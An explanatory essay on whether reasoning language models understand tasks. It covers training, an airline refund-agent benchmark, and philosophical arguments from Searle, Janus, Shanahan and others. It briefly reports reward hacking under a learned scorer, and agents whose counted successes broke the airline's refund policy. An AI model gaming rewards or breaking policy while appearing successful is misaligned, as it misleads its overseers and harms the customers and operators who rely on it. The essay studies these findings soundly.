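# Do Language Models That Simulate Reasoning Understand Their Tasks?

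## What does a language model do when it appears to reason?

Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software uses these probabilities to build longer text one token at a time. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out their working at length before they answer, and have connected them to tools so that they can pursue a goal for hours without help. The working often reads like a person thinking a problem through. Researchers disagree about whether a system that produces such text understands its task, and much of the disagreement is about how the system produces it.

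### Predicting the next token

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the word "unhappiness" as an example of what a model takes in. A common tokeniser, the program that cuts text up, splits it into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts these into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector, a list of values that training has tuned, and a mechanism called attention then mixes in information from the surrounding text, layer by layer. At first the vector for "bat" may carry features of both the animal and the sport. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, the animal features can drop out. After the last layer the network outputs one probability for every token in its vocabulary:

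$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

A language model computes the probability of each possible token in position *i*, given all the tokens before it. Suppose the text so far is "The flight was". The model might give "delayed" a probability of 0.5, "cancelled" 0.3 and "full" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.1 over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text.

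The software running the model can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Two runs that sample after "The flight was" will choose the same next word only about 35% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1², ignoring less probable words). Once the words differ, each run continues from its own text, so one may go on to a delay and a meal voucher and the other to a cancellation and a refund. Developers control how random the sampling is with a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.5 "delayed" rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 and "full" falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. As *T* approaches 0, the software almost always picks the most probable token.

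### From text predictor to reasoning model

Most developers keep their training recipes private, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version has 32 billion weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In pretraining, the model processed about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other material, and an algorithm adjusted the weights after each batch to make the actual next token a little more probable. Two shorter runs followed, the first on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve the model's mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and the second to train it to handle long documents. The three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors.

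Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. If a user asks it how to get a refund, it may well continue with a second question, since many web pages contain lists of questions. Developers then shape the model further through post-training. This usually starts with instruction tuning, which is more next-token training, but on examples of a request followed by a good response. Developers then commonly train the model on comparisons between better and worse responses. The resulting helpful assistant is a character in the text, which some philosophers insist on distinguishing from the model that generates it.

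Reinforcement learning is the training stage that turns a language model into a reasoning model. The model produces its own answers instead of imitating a supplied text. The answers are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. For chatbots, the scores have often come from human preferences. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no human feedback because it uses only tasks whose outcomes a program can check. Many reasoning tasks can be checked this way, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason the method became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1.

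The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a detailed account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a base model and skipped instruction tuning altogether. For each question they sampled 16 answers at temperature 1. A simple program then gave each answer a reward, *r*, for a correct final result (a number that matched, or code that passed its tests) and for putting the working between a pair of tags. Each answer's advantage, *A*, compares its reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

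$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the score measures only correctness, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, with limits on how far one update can move the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

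The advantage applies to an answer as a whole. If an answer reaches the right result through a faulty step, training reinforces that step along with everything else, since the program checks the result and the format but never whether one line follows from another. DeepSeek's researchers chose this crude check because they had found that when a second neural network does the scoring, large-scale training tends to raise the score without making the model better at the task.

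The crude check worked very well. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled repeatedly and took the most common answer, so the model was getting some problems right in some runs but not others.

Reinforcement learning itself probably teaches less of this than the before-and-after scores suggest, at least in some models. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included worked reasoning in Olmo 3's training before post-training began. They also warn that when test questions have leaked into the earlier data, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise scores as much as rewards for correct answers, so they screened the data for their own reinforcement-learning experiments. Still, the training as a whole makes a large difference. Olmo 3.1 Think, the reasoning version,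 scores 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, where the previous generation's instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.9%. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the newer model does worse, scoring 30.9% against 37.2%. The two models also differ in their pretraining, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the large gains are on the kind of task that a program can mark.

People often argue that a language model cannot be reasoning because all it does is predict the next word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Rejecting this argument does not show that language models reason. Millière and Buckner say that analysing the training set-up is often not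 enough, so researchers have to study the trained models themselves.

### How written steps feed back into the model

The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. The model generates it one token at a time, the same way it generates any other text. Each new token is added to the input for the next, so the chain of thought is part of the input when the model generates its answer.

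If a model asked for 17 × 24 answers immediately, it has to produce "408" with only the computation its layers perform for those few tokens. If it first writes "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", both partial results are in its input when it reaches the sum, and adding 340 and 68 is much easier. Formally, the model then draws the answer from P(answer | question, steps) instead of P(answer | question), where the steps are its own earlier output. Mistakes in the steps also affect the answer. If the model writes "17 × 4 = 78", the most likely continuation may well be 418.

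Before reasoning models existed, adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt was enough to improve results on complex tasks, as *DeepSeek-R1* recounts. Reinforcement learning made this step-by-step writing longer and the default. During training, DeepSeek's model went from short answers to ones of hundreds or thousands of tokens, with more passages that went back over earlier steps or tried another route. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages, which the researchers called an "aha moment". That name seems generous, because the reward favours any writing habit that tends to precede right answers, including going back over earlier steps, so "wait" would become more frequent whether or not anything like a sudden insight had occurred.

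The training also gave the model no reason to write for a human reader, and its working sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the version it released to the public as R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the text easier to read but the results slightly worse. Whether the written steps actually produce the answer is a separate and much disputed question.

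### An agent that handles airline refunds

An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take many actions towards a goal. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the instructions, the tools, and any memory or retries. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and some arguments in an agreed format. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, so the model never accesses a database or web page directly. The loop stops when the task ends or when it reaches the scaffold's limit.

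Researchers have tested language models as customer service agents for a simulated airline since *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which includes 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The agent's instructions contain the airline's policy in plain English. At each turn, the agent outputs either a message to the customer or a tool call, with at most 30 actions per task. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a later version's list of 14 tools, including tools for looking up a reservation, cancelling it, sending a compensation certificate and transferring the customer to a human.

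The policy is short but complicated. Anyone may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. After 24 hours, business-class passengers may always cancel, but those in economy or basic economy need travel insurance and a health or weather reason that it covers. Refunds go to the original payment method in 5 to 7 business days. Before changing a booking, the agent must list the planned actions and get an explicit yes. If a customer complains about a cancelled flight and asks for compensation, the agent may offer a $100 certificate per passenger, but only if the customer is a silver or gold member, has insurance or is flying business.

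Suppose an ordinary member booked a basic economy seat three days ago without insurance and wants her money back because her plans have changed. The model should look up her profile and reservation, compare the booking time with the current time given in the policy, and decline. The cancellation tool does not check any of this, so if the model writes the call, the scaffold cancels the booking. The rule exists only as a paragraph in the model's input, and whether the airline follows it depends on which tokens the model generates next.

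According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), such an agent usually goes wrong by giving incorrect information, breaking the policy, leaving a transaction unfinished or misreading what the customer wants. It also fails inconsistently. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran each task four times with GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. The agent succeeded in 60% of airline runs, but in all four runs on only 44% of the tasks. Lowering the model's temperature would not remove this variation entirely. Yao and colleagues set their agent's temperature to 0, but its conversations could still diverge because the simulated customer, at temperature 1, worded the same request differently each time.

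Scores also depend on the scaffold, or at least on the set-up as a whole. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models and model settings on the 50 airline tasks, using one general-purpose scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and GPT-5 scored 30%, half of what Cao and colleagues measured for GPT-5. The two tests may also have differed in other ways, such as how much working the model was allowed to write, so the gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. Anyone quoting a GPT-5 score on the airline tasks therefore has to say which test it came from.

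### Performance, competence and unfamiliar cases

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's performance on a test from its competence, the underlying capacity the test is meant to reveal. Millière and Buckner treat performance as defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn the inference. For example, a model may do well because it saw the test questions in training, or because it relies on a surface pattern that happens to correlate with the right answers.

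In the 2024 customer service tests, the original scores could not show how much the model relied on the written policy. Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the agent's instructions and reran the tests with GPT-4o, then a leading model. On a companion set of online shopping tasks, success fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Most of the model's successes there evidently owed little to reading the rules, because common sense about returns and exchanges covers most of what the rules require. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, success dropped from 33.2% to 10.8%, so the model was making some use of the policy there.

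Newer models succeed more often, but their success is not much better evidence of competence. The test marks a run as successful if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received certain facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that an agent could pass without getting the customer's confirmation. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline desk, records whether the agent was judged to comply with policy but doesn't count this in the score. Cao and colleagues checked how GPT-5 and two other models behaved in the airline and shopping tasks, and found violations in 27% to 78% of the reported successes, depending on the model and the domain. GPT-5 did the judging, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, although the researchers also reviewed 131 cases by hand.

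A model's failures can also mislead us about what it understands. In the 2024 tests, models did worse when they had to write their tool calls as formatted text than when they used their built-in calling format. The rules and the customers were the same in both conditions, so it would be odd to conclude that a model understood refunds in one format but not in the other.

Tests also differ in how closely they resemble what the model has already seen. A model interpolates when it succeeds on cases that are close enough to its training examples. It extrapolates, or generalises out of distribution, when it succeeds on cases that differ from those examples in a way that matters to the task. Handling a request in unusual slang to cancel an insured ticket because of illness is probably interpolation, since the internet contains many refund requests and airline rules. Handling a request to an airline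 that refunds basic economy on demand but never refunds business class would be closer to extrapolation, because the words are familiar but the usual association between expensive tickets and generous terms gives the wrong answer. A sceptic who accepts that models produce new text can still hold that they succeed mainly by interpolating. Millière and Buckner take this position seriously because small changes in wording or structure sometimes ruin a model's results.

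"Closely enough" is difficult to judge. When a model is trained on trillions of tokens, researchers can't easily tell what was not in the training data in some form, and those with different notions of similarity can classify the same test differently. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, which is a large part of why releases like Olmo 3 are useful.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Yet models of the same kind still break refund rules written in their instructions. A human employee who did this would seem not to understand the rules.

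## Can a simulation of reasoning be reasoning?

When a language model playing a customer service agent gets a refund rule wrong, the mistake could be attributed to the network that generates the text or to the agent the text depicts. There is no such ambiguity when a human employee breaks the rule. Some writers think much of the confusion about whether language models reason comes from failing to distinguish the network from the agent.

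### One model, many characters

*Simulators* (Janus, 2022) compares a language model to the laws of physics. When a student gets an exam question wrong, we don't say that physics got it wrong, since the same laws govern the student who got it right. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters and processes in its text simulacra. The simulator is a rule for getting from the text so far to the next token, and simulacra unfold as software applies that rule repeatedly.

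Suppose a language model is given a text claiming that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. If the text reads like a textbook, the model may continue: "Let the numbers be 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even." If it reads like a struggling pupil's homework, the model may continue: "3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, so it always works." The same weights produce both continuations. The second argument doesn't prove the claim, but it is a good output for a model trained purely to predict text, because struggling pupils often write arguments like it.

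According to Janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to a limit set by the model's own capability. Success is therefore stronger evidence of what a model can do than failure is of what it can't. A model that can find the algebraic proof can also write the pupil's attempt, but it can write the expert's version only if it can find the proof or has memorised it.

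A wrong answer may therefore show only that the prompt led the model to simulate the wrong character. Janus quotes a user who told a model to simulate a "supersmart version of itself" and immediately got the correct answer. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Janus' Simulators*, explains that the model was at first completing a text about the question rather than answering it.

Milička (2024) goes further in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, arguing that "language models cannot do this" only ever means that researchers failed to find an entity, based on the model, that can. This is a useful warning, but I doubt anyone should take it literally, because then no number of failures would count against a model. Some limits also don't depend on which character the model simulates. Millière and Buckner point out that complexity theory can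 be used to prove that certain problems are beyond a given architecture unless developers change it or let it work in steps. And knowing that another prompt would have produced a more careful agent is of little use to an airline that relies on the model.

### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop the same idea for chatbots. They want a way to use ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" without attributing human psychology to a network. Their proposal is to say that a chatbot plays a character who believes and wants things. The character is not fixed in advance, as it would be for an actor with a script. The model is closer to an improviser, with many possible characters still open at any point, and the authors call this range a superposition of simulacra. They mean a probability distribution, which one can write as a sum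 over characters *s*:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{text}) \, P(\text{next} \mid s, \text{text})$$

Suppose the opening lines of the proof fit an expert and a weak pupil equally well. The next line is "Let the numbers be 2a + 1 and 2b + 1", which has a probability of 0.6 if the writer is the expert and 0.05 if it is the pupil. After that line, the probability that the writer is the expert rises from 50% to about 92% (0.30 out of 0.325). A careless line would instead make the pupil more probable, and further careless lines more likely. The formula describes the text the model produces, and Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the network represents any characters internally.

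Their best illustration is the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot may pick nothing and just give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot might name a piano, but if the player regenerates that reply, it might name a wardrobe, which fits the earlier answers equally well. They add that a hidden monologue in which the chatbot records its object would easily fix this. Reasoning models now have something like this in their chain of thought, provided the software keeps that text from one turn to the next.

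Regenerating answers also helps to tell different kinds of false statements apart. If an airline agent gives a customer a different wrong refund deadline each time, it is making the deadline up. If it gives the same wrong deadline every time, the error is probably in its weights or its instructions, which is closer to a person repeating a falsehood in good faith. A character who deceives on purpose may also be consistent within one conversation, but is likely to give inconsistent answers when different customers ask the same question.

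Shanahan and colleagues stress that the results of role play are real. When the simulated agent calls the airline's cancellation tool, a passenger loses their seat.

### After reinforcement learning

Both accounts are about base models, but the models people now use for hard tasks have been through extensive post-training. Janus's argument depends on the fact that nobody samples the model's output during pretraining and scores its consequences. Pretraining only scores how well the model predicts the next token of an existing text, so it doesn't reward steering the text anywhere. DeepSeek's training, by contrast, rewarded whole answers for their results. Janus contrasts simulators with reinforcement learning throughout, but leaves open whether the two converge when all the training data comes from an agent that maximises a reward. Shanahan and colleagues say that the distinction between simulator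 and simulacrum may start to break down after fine-tuning.

One way to defend the view is to say that post-training selects a character. According to Alexander, a model punished for simulating bad characters and rewarded for simulating good ones ends up simulating only the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. But some evidence suggests that a model can still simulate other characters after post-training. Milička reports that when a user explained simulator theory to the default assistant of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's leading model in early 2024, it readily took on a new role, usually a non-human one. A current reasoning model can presumably still write the weak pupil's homework if asked.

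Selection doesn't explain everything, though. DeepSeek's model came to mix English and Chinese in its working, which few human authors do when writing mathematics. Such text is best explained by the fact that it tended to precede rewarded answers, and its likelihood as a continuation of human writing now explains little. So the simulator view still describes well the range of characters a model can produce, but it poorly explains why a reasoning model's working looks as it does. Failures also become more informative. A base model that gets a proof wrong may be imitating someone who would have got it wrong, but that explanation is much less plausible for a model trained for months to get proofs right.

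### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument that simulated thinking isn't thinking comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which responded to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands the story.

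Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the people call the batches a script (background knowledge about restaurants), a story and some questions, or that they call the symbols he returns answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. Since he has done everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. A program handles symbols by their form, or syntax, which doesn't supply their meaning, or semantics.

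The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument as intended to show that digital computers cannot possibly understand language or think. Searle's own conclusion is a little narrower. He thinks brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. He denies that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program.

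Searle meant his argument to cover any program, including one like a language model, whose rules nobody writes by hand. In principle, he could compute the next token of the larger Olmo 3 model himself. It has 32 billion weights, so at one multiplication per second, one token would take him about a thousand years. This suggests some caution about an intuition that comes from picturing a man with a rulebook and a few baskets of paper, though it doesn't refute the argument.

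Defenders of strong AI reply that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system made up of him, the rules, the paper and the stored symbols does understand it. Searle calls this the systems reply. He answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so neither would the system.

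I don't think this last step works. A process a man carries out in his head could have properties that he lacks or can't report. If he memorised a chess program written in number codes, he could produce strong moves without knowing that chess was involved, and his denial that he was playing any game would tell us little about the quality of the moves. Searle has a stronger argument when he asks for a positive reason to believe that the system understands. He says the only reason given is that its answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is the question in dispute.

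The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causal connections to the things they stand for. Searle says this concedes that there is more to thought than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match. A language model working as an airline agent is in a similar position, since it receives the result of a database lookup as more tokens. Searle's answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because he describes what the man inside can work out and assumes that the robot can't work out more.

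### A storm and a sum

Searle ends by arguing more generally that we have no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand, since a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet and a simulated fire burns nothing down.

He is obviously right about storms, because a simulation of rain contains no water. But suppose a computer simulates an old mechanical adding machine, wheel by wheel, and someone enters 17 + 25. The simulated wheels turn and the display shows 42, an actual sum that a shopkeeper could use to charge a customer. Addition consists of getting from numbers to their sum, so a good enough simulation of that process also adds.

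Searle says that if you type "2 plus 2" into a computer, it prints "4" but has no idea that "4" means 4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that on the weaker view of AI, which Searle accepts, even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. Yet Searle also concedes that his desk adding machine can calculate without intentionality, the property of being about something. If a machine can calculate without grasping what its symbols are about, perhaps it can also reason without grasping them.

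Whether a simulation of reasoning can be reasoning depends on whether reasoning is more like addition, which a computer simulating it actually performs, or more like rain, which a computer only represents. Searle compares thought to lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemistry. He would need to argue for that comparison, which the storm example only illustrates. There is a good case that deduction, at least, is more like addition. If a simulated mathematician produces a valid proof of an open problem, it is a real proof that other mathematicians can check and build on. But producing the proof may not be enough to show that the simulation understands the theorem.

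### Four standards for reasoning

Philosophers also disagree about what reasoning requires in people. Millière and Buckner compare four standards, and it helps to apply each to one small inference: uninsured basic economy tickets aren't refundable after 24 hours, and this one is three days old, so the airline won't refund it.

Paul Boghossian's "taking condition" sets the most demanding standard for reasoning. A person infers a conclusion only if she takes the premises to justify it. It isn't enough that thoughts about the refund policy cause her to decline a refund. She must have beliefs and hold them as reasons, so by this standard, if language models have no beliefs, they don't reason. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think models do have beliefs, because we already say, literally and reliably, that models answer questions, and answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. Others object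 that a model's output changes too much with the wording of a prompt to reflect stable beliefs. The text can't settle the question, because a reasoner and a simulator depicting a reasoner would both write "because your ticket is uninsured, I can't refund it."

Many philosophers reject this standard as too intellectual, because it rules out animals and much of people's unconscious thinking. Nicholas Shea looks instead at the kind of computation involved. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" is content-specific, since it depends on a learned link between those particular words. Applying the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" is non-content-specific, because the procedure is the same whatever P and Q are about. A model that declines the refund because "basic economy" usually appears near "non-refundable" is making a content-specific transition. If the model is instead applying the policy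 as a rule, it should be just as accurate when the terms for basic economy and business class are swapped.

People don't meet this standard consistently either. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do much better when the rule is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers, although the logic is the same. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found similar content effects in language models in 2024. So sensitivity to content can't disqualify a model unless it also disqualifies people. A model would fail Shea's test only if all its links were content-specific.

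Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum add two conditions to Shea's. In what they call a bare inferential transition, the computation must run on representations structured like sentences, and it must follow a logical rule that preserves truth. The system need not be aware of its reasons. A chain of thought is made of sentences, but the first condition applies to the states that do the inferring, which in a language model are vectors. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether these vectors have the right structure.

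Buckner's own standard is deliberately minimal, so that it includes flexible thinking in animals without language. Sorting a new case by its resemblance to known ones can count as inference, even without sentences or strict logic, if the reasoner relies on heuristics that suit its environment. In the refund case, a model would meet this standard by using a general procedure that responds to the structure of the case, but not by retrieving a memorised reply.

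Millière and Buckner call the case for reasoning by language models "somewhat tenuous" on the demanding views. On the computational views, they find increasingly suggestive evidence that such networks can meet the standard in principle, if not in practice. So two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it reasons. I think Shea's distinction is the most useful of the four for deciding whether to rely on a model, because it predicts that a non-content-specific procedure should keep working when the content becomes unfamiliar.

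### Simulated reasoning as a limited kind of reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept that reasoning models imitate human thinking, but argue that the imitation is itself a form of reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say that reasoning can be purely behavioural. A reasoning model gets information from its own output by writing out steps, testing an approach, finding an error and trying again. This is one reason Kempt and Lavie want to retire the term "stochastic parrots" for language models.

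Kempt and Lavie support this with comparisons to people. Children learn to reason largely by imitating others, long before they grasp the principles. Adults use rules of thumb they couldn't justify, and much practical skill is knowing how to do something without being able to explain how. Few people reason like Aristotle or Newton, so it would be odd to demand this of a machine. Still, they consider simulated reasoning only a subset of reasoning, and a brittle one, because a single wrong step can carry through to the answer and a lack of common sense leads to errors that few people would make.

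The comparisons with people are persuasive, but the argument depends too heavily on the definition. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. Its behaviour would be flawless, but almost nobody would say that it reasons. Kempt and Lavie could answer that the table's replies don't come from the machine's "own intellectual capacity". But that phrase describes how a system produces its answers, so their standard isn't purely behavioural. Language models are not lookup tables, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models have a limited capacity to memorise and produce text found nowhere in their training data. But Kempt and Lavie's conclusion needs this evidence, which concerns how the models produce text as well as what they produce.

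Their main opponents are Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who argued in 2024 that computation, which relates inputs to outputs, is different from causal reasoning. In their view, people have theories about what causes what, so they can rule some things out as impossible whatever the data look like. As Kempt and Lavie describe the argument, language models can't form such theories because they have no experience of the world, so they confuse cases that look alike but have different causes. Felin and Holweg call this difference a data-belief asymmetry.

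A customer might ask for a refund because, she says, a storm on Tuesday made her miss a flight on Monday. Her request resembles many legitimate ones, with a storm, a missed flight and an apology. A system that works only by resemblance might approve it, but anyone who thinks about causes will see that Tuesday's storm can't be the reason she missed Monday's flight.

Current models would probably catch this one. Kempt and Lavie reply similarly that models already correct themselves, and that if they became as reliable as causal reasoners, the asymmetry would no longer explain much. Because this reply depends on models becoming that reliable, it will not satisfy someone who thinks they are limited in principle. A stronger reply is that the objection, as they report it, implies that language models cannot do strict deduction at all, which is hard to reconcile with models that write valid proofs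 for competition problems. The objection is more plausible for causal judgements about everyday life, where no program checks the answers and a model can learn only from other people's descriptions.

### What the redescription fallacy leaves open

The redescription fallacy reduces a model to its training objective. The same faulty reasoning would conclude that humans can't do algebra because natural selection favours only reproduction. But Millière and Buckner allow that training data and objectives plausibly constrain what a model can learn. An argument that text alone carries too little information about causes legitimately appeals to such a constraint and might be right, so Felin and Holweg should not be dismissed as merely committing the fallacy.

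Searle doesn't commit the fallacy either. His argument doesn't depend on how a program was made, so it applies equally to a model trained to predict text, a model trained to prove theorems and a program written by hand. Pointing out that post-training goes beyond prediction therefore doesn't answer it.

Enthusiasts can make the same mistake by concluding that developers have taught a model to reason because they rewarded it for solving reasoning problems and its scores rose. They, too, are inferring how the system works from the objective used to train it. Millière and Buckner note that there is nothing very mysterious about a model producing plausible chess moves if its training data contains thousands of games. Two networks could earn the same reward on refund cases even if one applied the policy and the other matched each request to similar ones from training, so the reward wouldn't show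 which method each network used.

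## What would it take for a system to understand a task?

Many people would say that a network that applies the refund policy understands it, and that one that matches each request to similar old ones does not, even if the two always give the same answers. Others would say that two networks that always give the same answers understand the policy equally well. Researchers are also divided. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of 480 people working on natural-language processing, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Models have improved a great deal since then, but higher scores will only persuade people who already think that a score can show understanding.

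*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking "Does S understand T?" and saying exactly what S and T are. For the airline, S could be the language model alone or the model together with its tools. The model can't find out when a customer booked without the lookup tool, so the airline presumably cares about the combination. T could be the wording of the policy, the conditions under which a customer may cancel, or the airline's reasons for those conditions. An agent could understand the conditions without knowing why an airline would want them.

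### Predicting an agent by giving it a mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a person running towards a bus stop. If we assume that she wants to catch the bus, we can predict, without knowing anything about her muscles or brain, that she will wave to the driver. For Dennett, having beliefs just means being a system whose behaviour this stance predicts reliably and in detail.

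The best argument for applying the same standard to language models is that we have no better one for people, since nobody can observe another person's understanding directly. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that critics who say models lack "real" understanding often rely on Searle's Chinese room and seldom explain what real understanding would be. They propose that we attribute mental states to a system when doing so is useful. For example, a customer who thinks an airline's AI agent has confused her two bookings can work out what to type next, which she couldn't do from a list of the network's weights. A physical model is more useful for landing a rover on Mars, so there is no reason to attribute desires to the rover.

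This makes understanding depend partly on who is judging. Van Dijk and colleagues accept that scientists may reasonably refuse to attribute mental states that customers attribute, because scientists also want their descriptions to be simple, to apply widely and to fit their other theories. That dependence is a serious drawback, because if a customer and a scientist disagree about whether the agent understands the policy, most people would expect at least one of them to be wrong.

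In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is literally a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from the observation that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you. They then link this to other mental capacities. Anything that reliably and correctly answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions have intentions behind them, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals can reason. They treat each link as a reasonable inference that strong evidence could overturn, so they don't need a particular theory of what a mind is.

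The argument depends mostly on its starting observation. A sceptic who thinks that ChatGPT only appears to understand the question will reject that observation, and the links won't change her mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are opaque too, yet we easily discover that they have rich mental lives without examining their neurons. They also warn against the "performance–existence fallacy" of treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children make things up and wander off in the middle of a conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Aliens with perfect memories would also be wrong to conclude that we have no minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

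They are right about minds in general, but that is less help in deciding whether a system understands a particular task. A child who gets most subtractions wrong certainly has a mind but probably doesn't understand subtraction. They infer knowledge from answers only when the answers are reliable and correct. ChatGPT may well meet that condition for European capitals, but GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs on only 44% of the airline tasks, so the inference is much weaker for refunds.

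### Blockhead

The standard objection to any account based on behaviour alone is Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table. We could predict its replies very well by treating it as an intelligent person, but it only finds matching strings. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Nobody could build Blockhead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible conversations of just 100 tokens (50,000¹⁰⁰). Even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, the table would need vastly more entries than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A defender of the behavioural account can therefore say that any system that could exist and handle so many conversations must be doing something cleverer than looking up replies. This is true of language models at least to some extent. The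 larger Olmo 3 model processed about 170 tokens of pretraining text per weight, so it can't be a complete table of that text.

The reply is a good one, but it gives up part of the original claim. If we trust good conversation because only clever processing could produce it in practice, then conversation is evidence of understanding, and understanding itself is something else. Chen and colleagues show why this matters with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for a fixed set of times. EQUATION calculates the distance from the time and the strength of gravity:

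$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. A scientist who thinks test performance constitutes understanding will prefer LOOK-UP, while one who thinks performance is only indirect evidence of it may prefer EQUATION, since it represents how distance depends on time.

A behavioural account can still favour EQUATION if the test includes new cases. If LOOK-UP's table contains only whole seconds, it has no answer for 1.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 11 metres. Blockhead passes this kind of test only because Block stipulated that its table contains every case. No real refund agent has such a table, and an airline can always invent a new policy.

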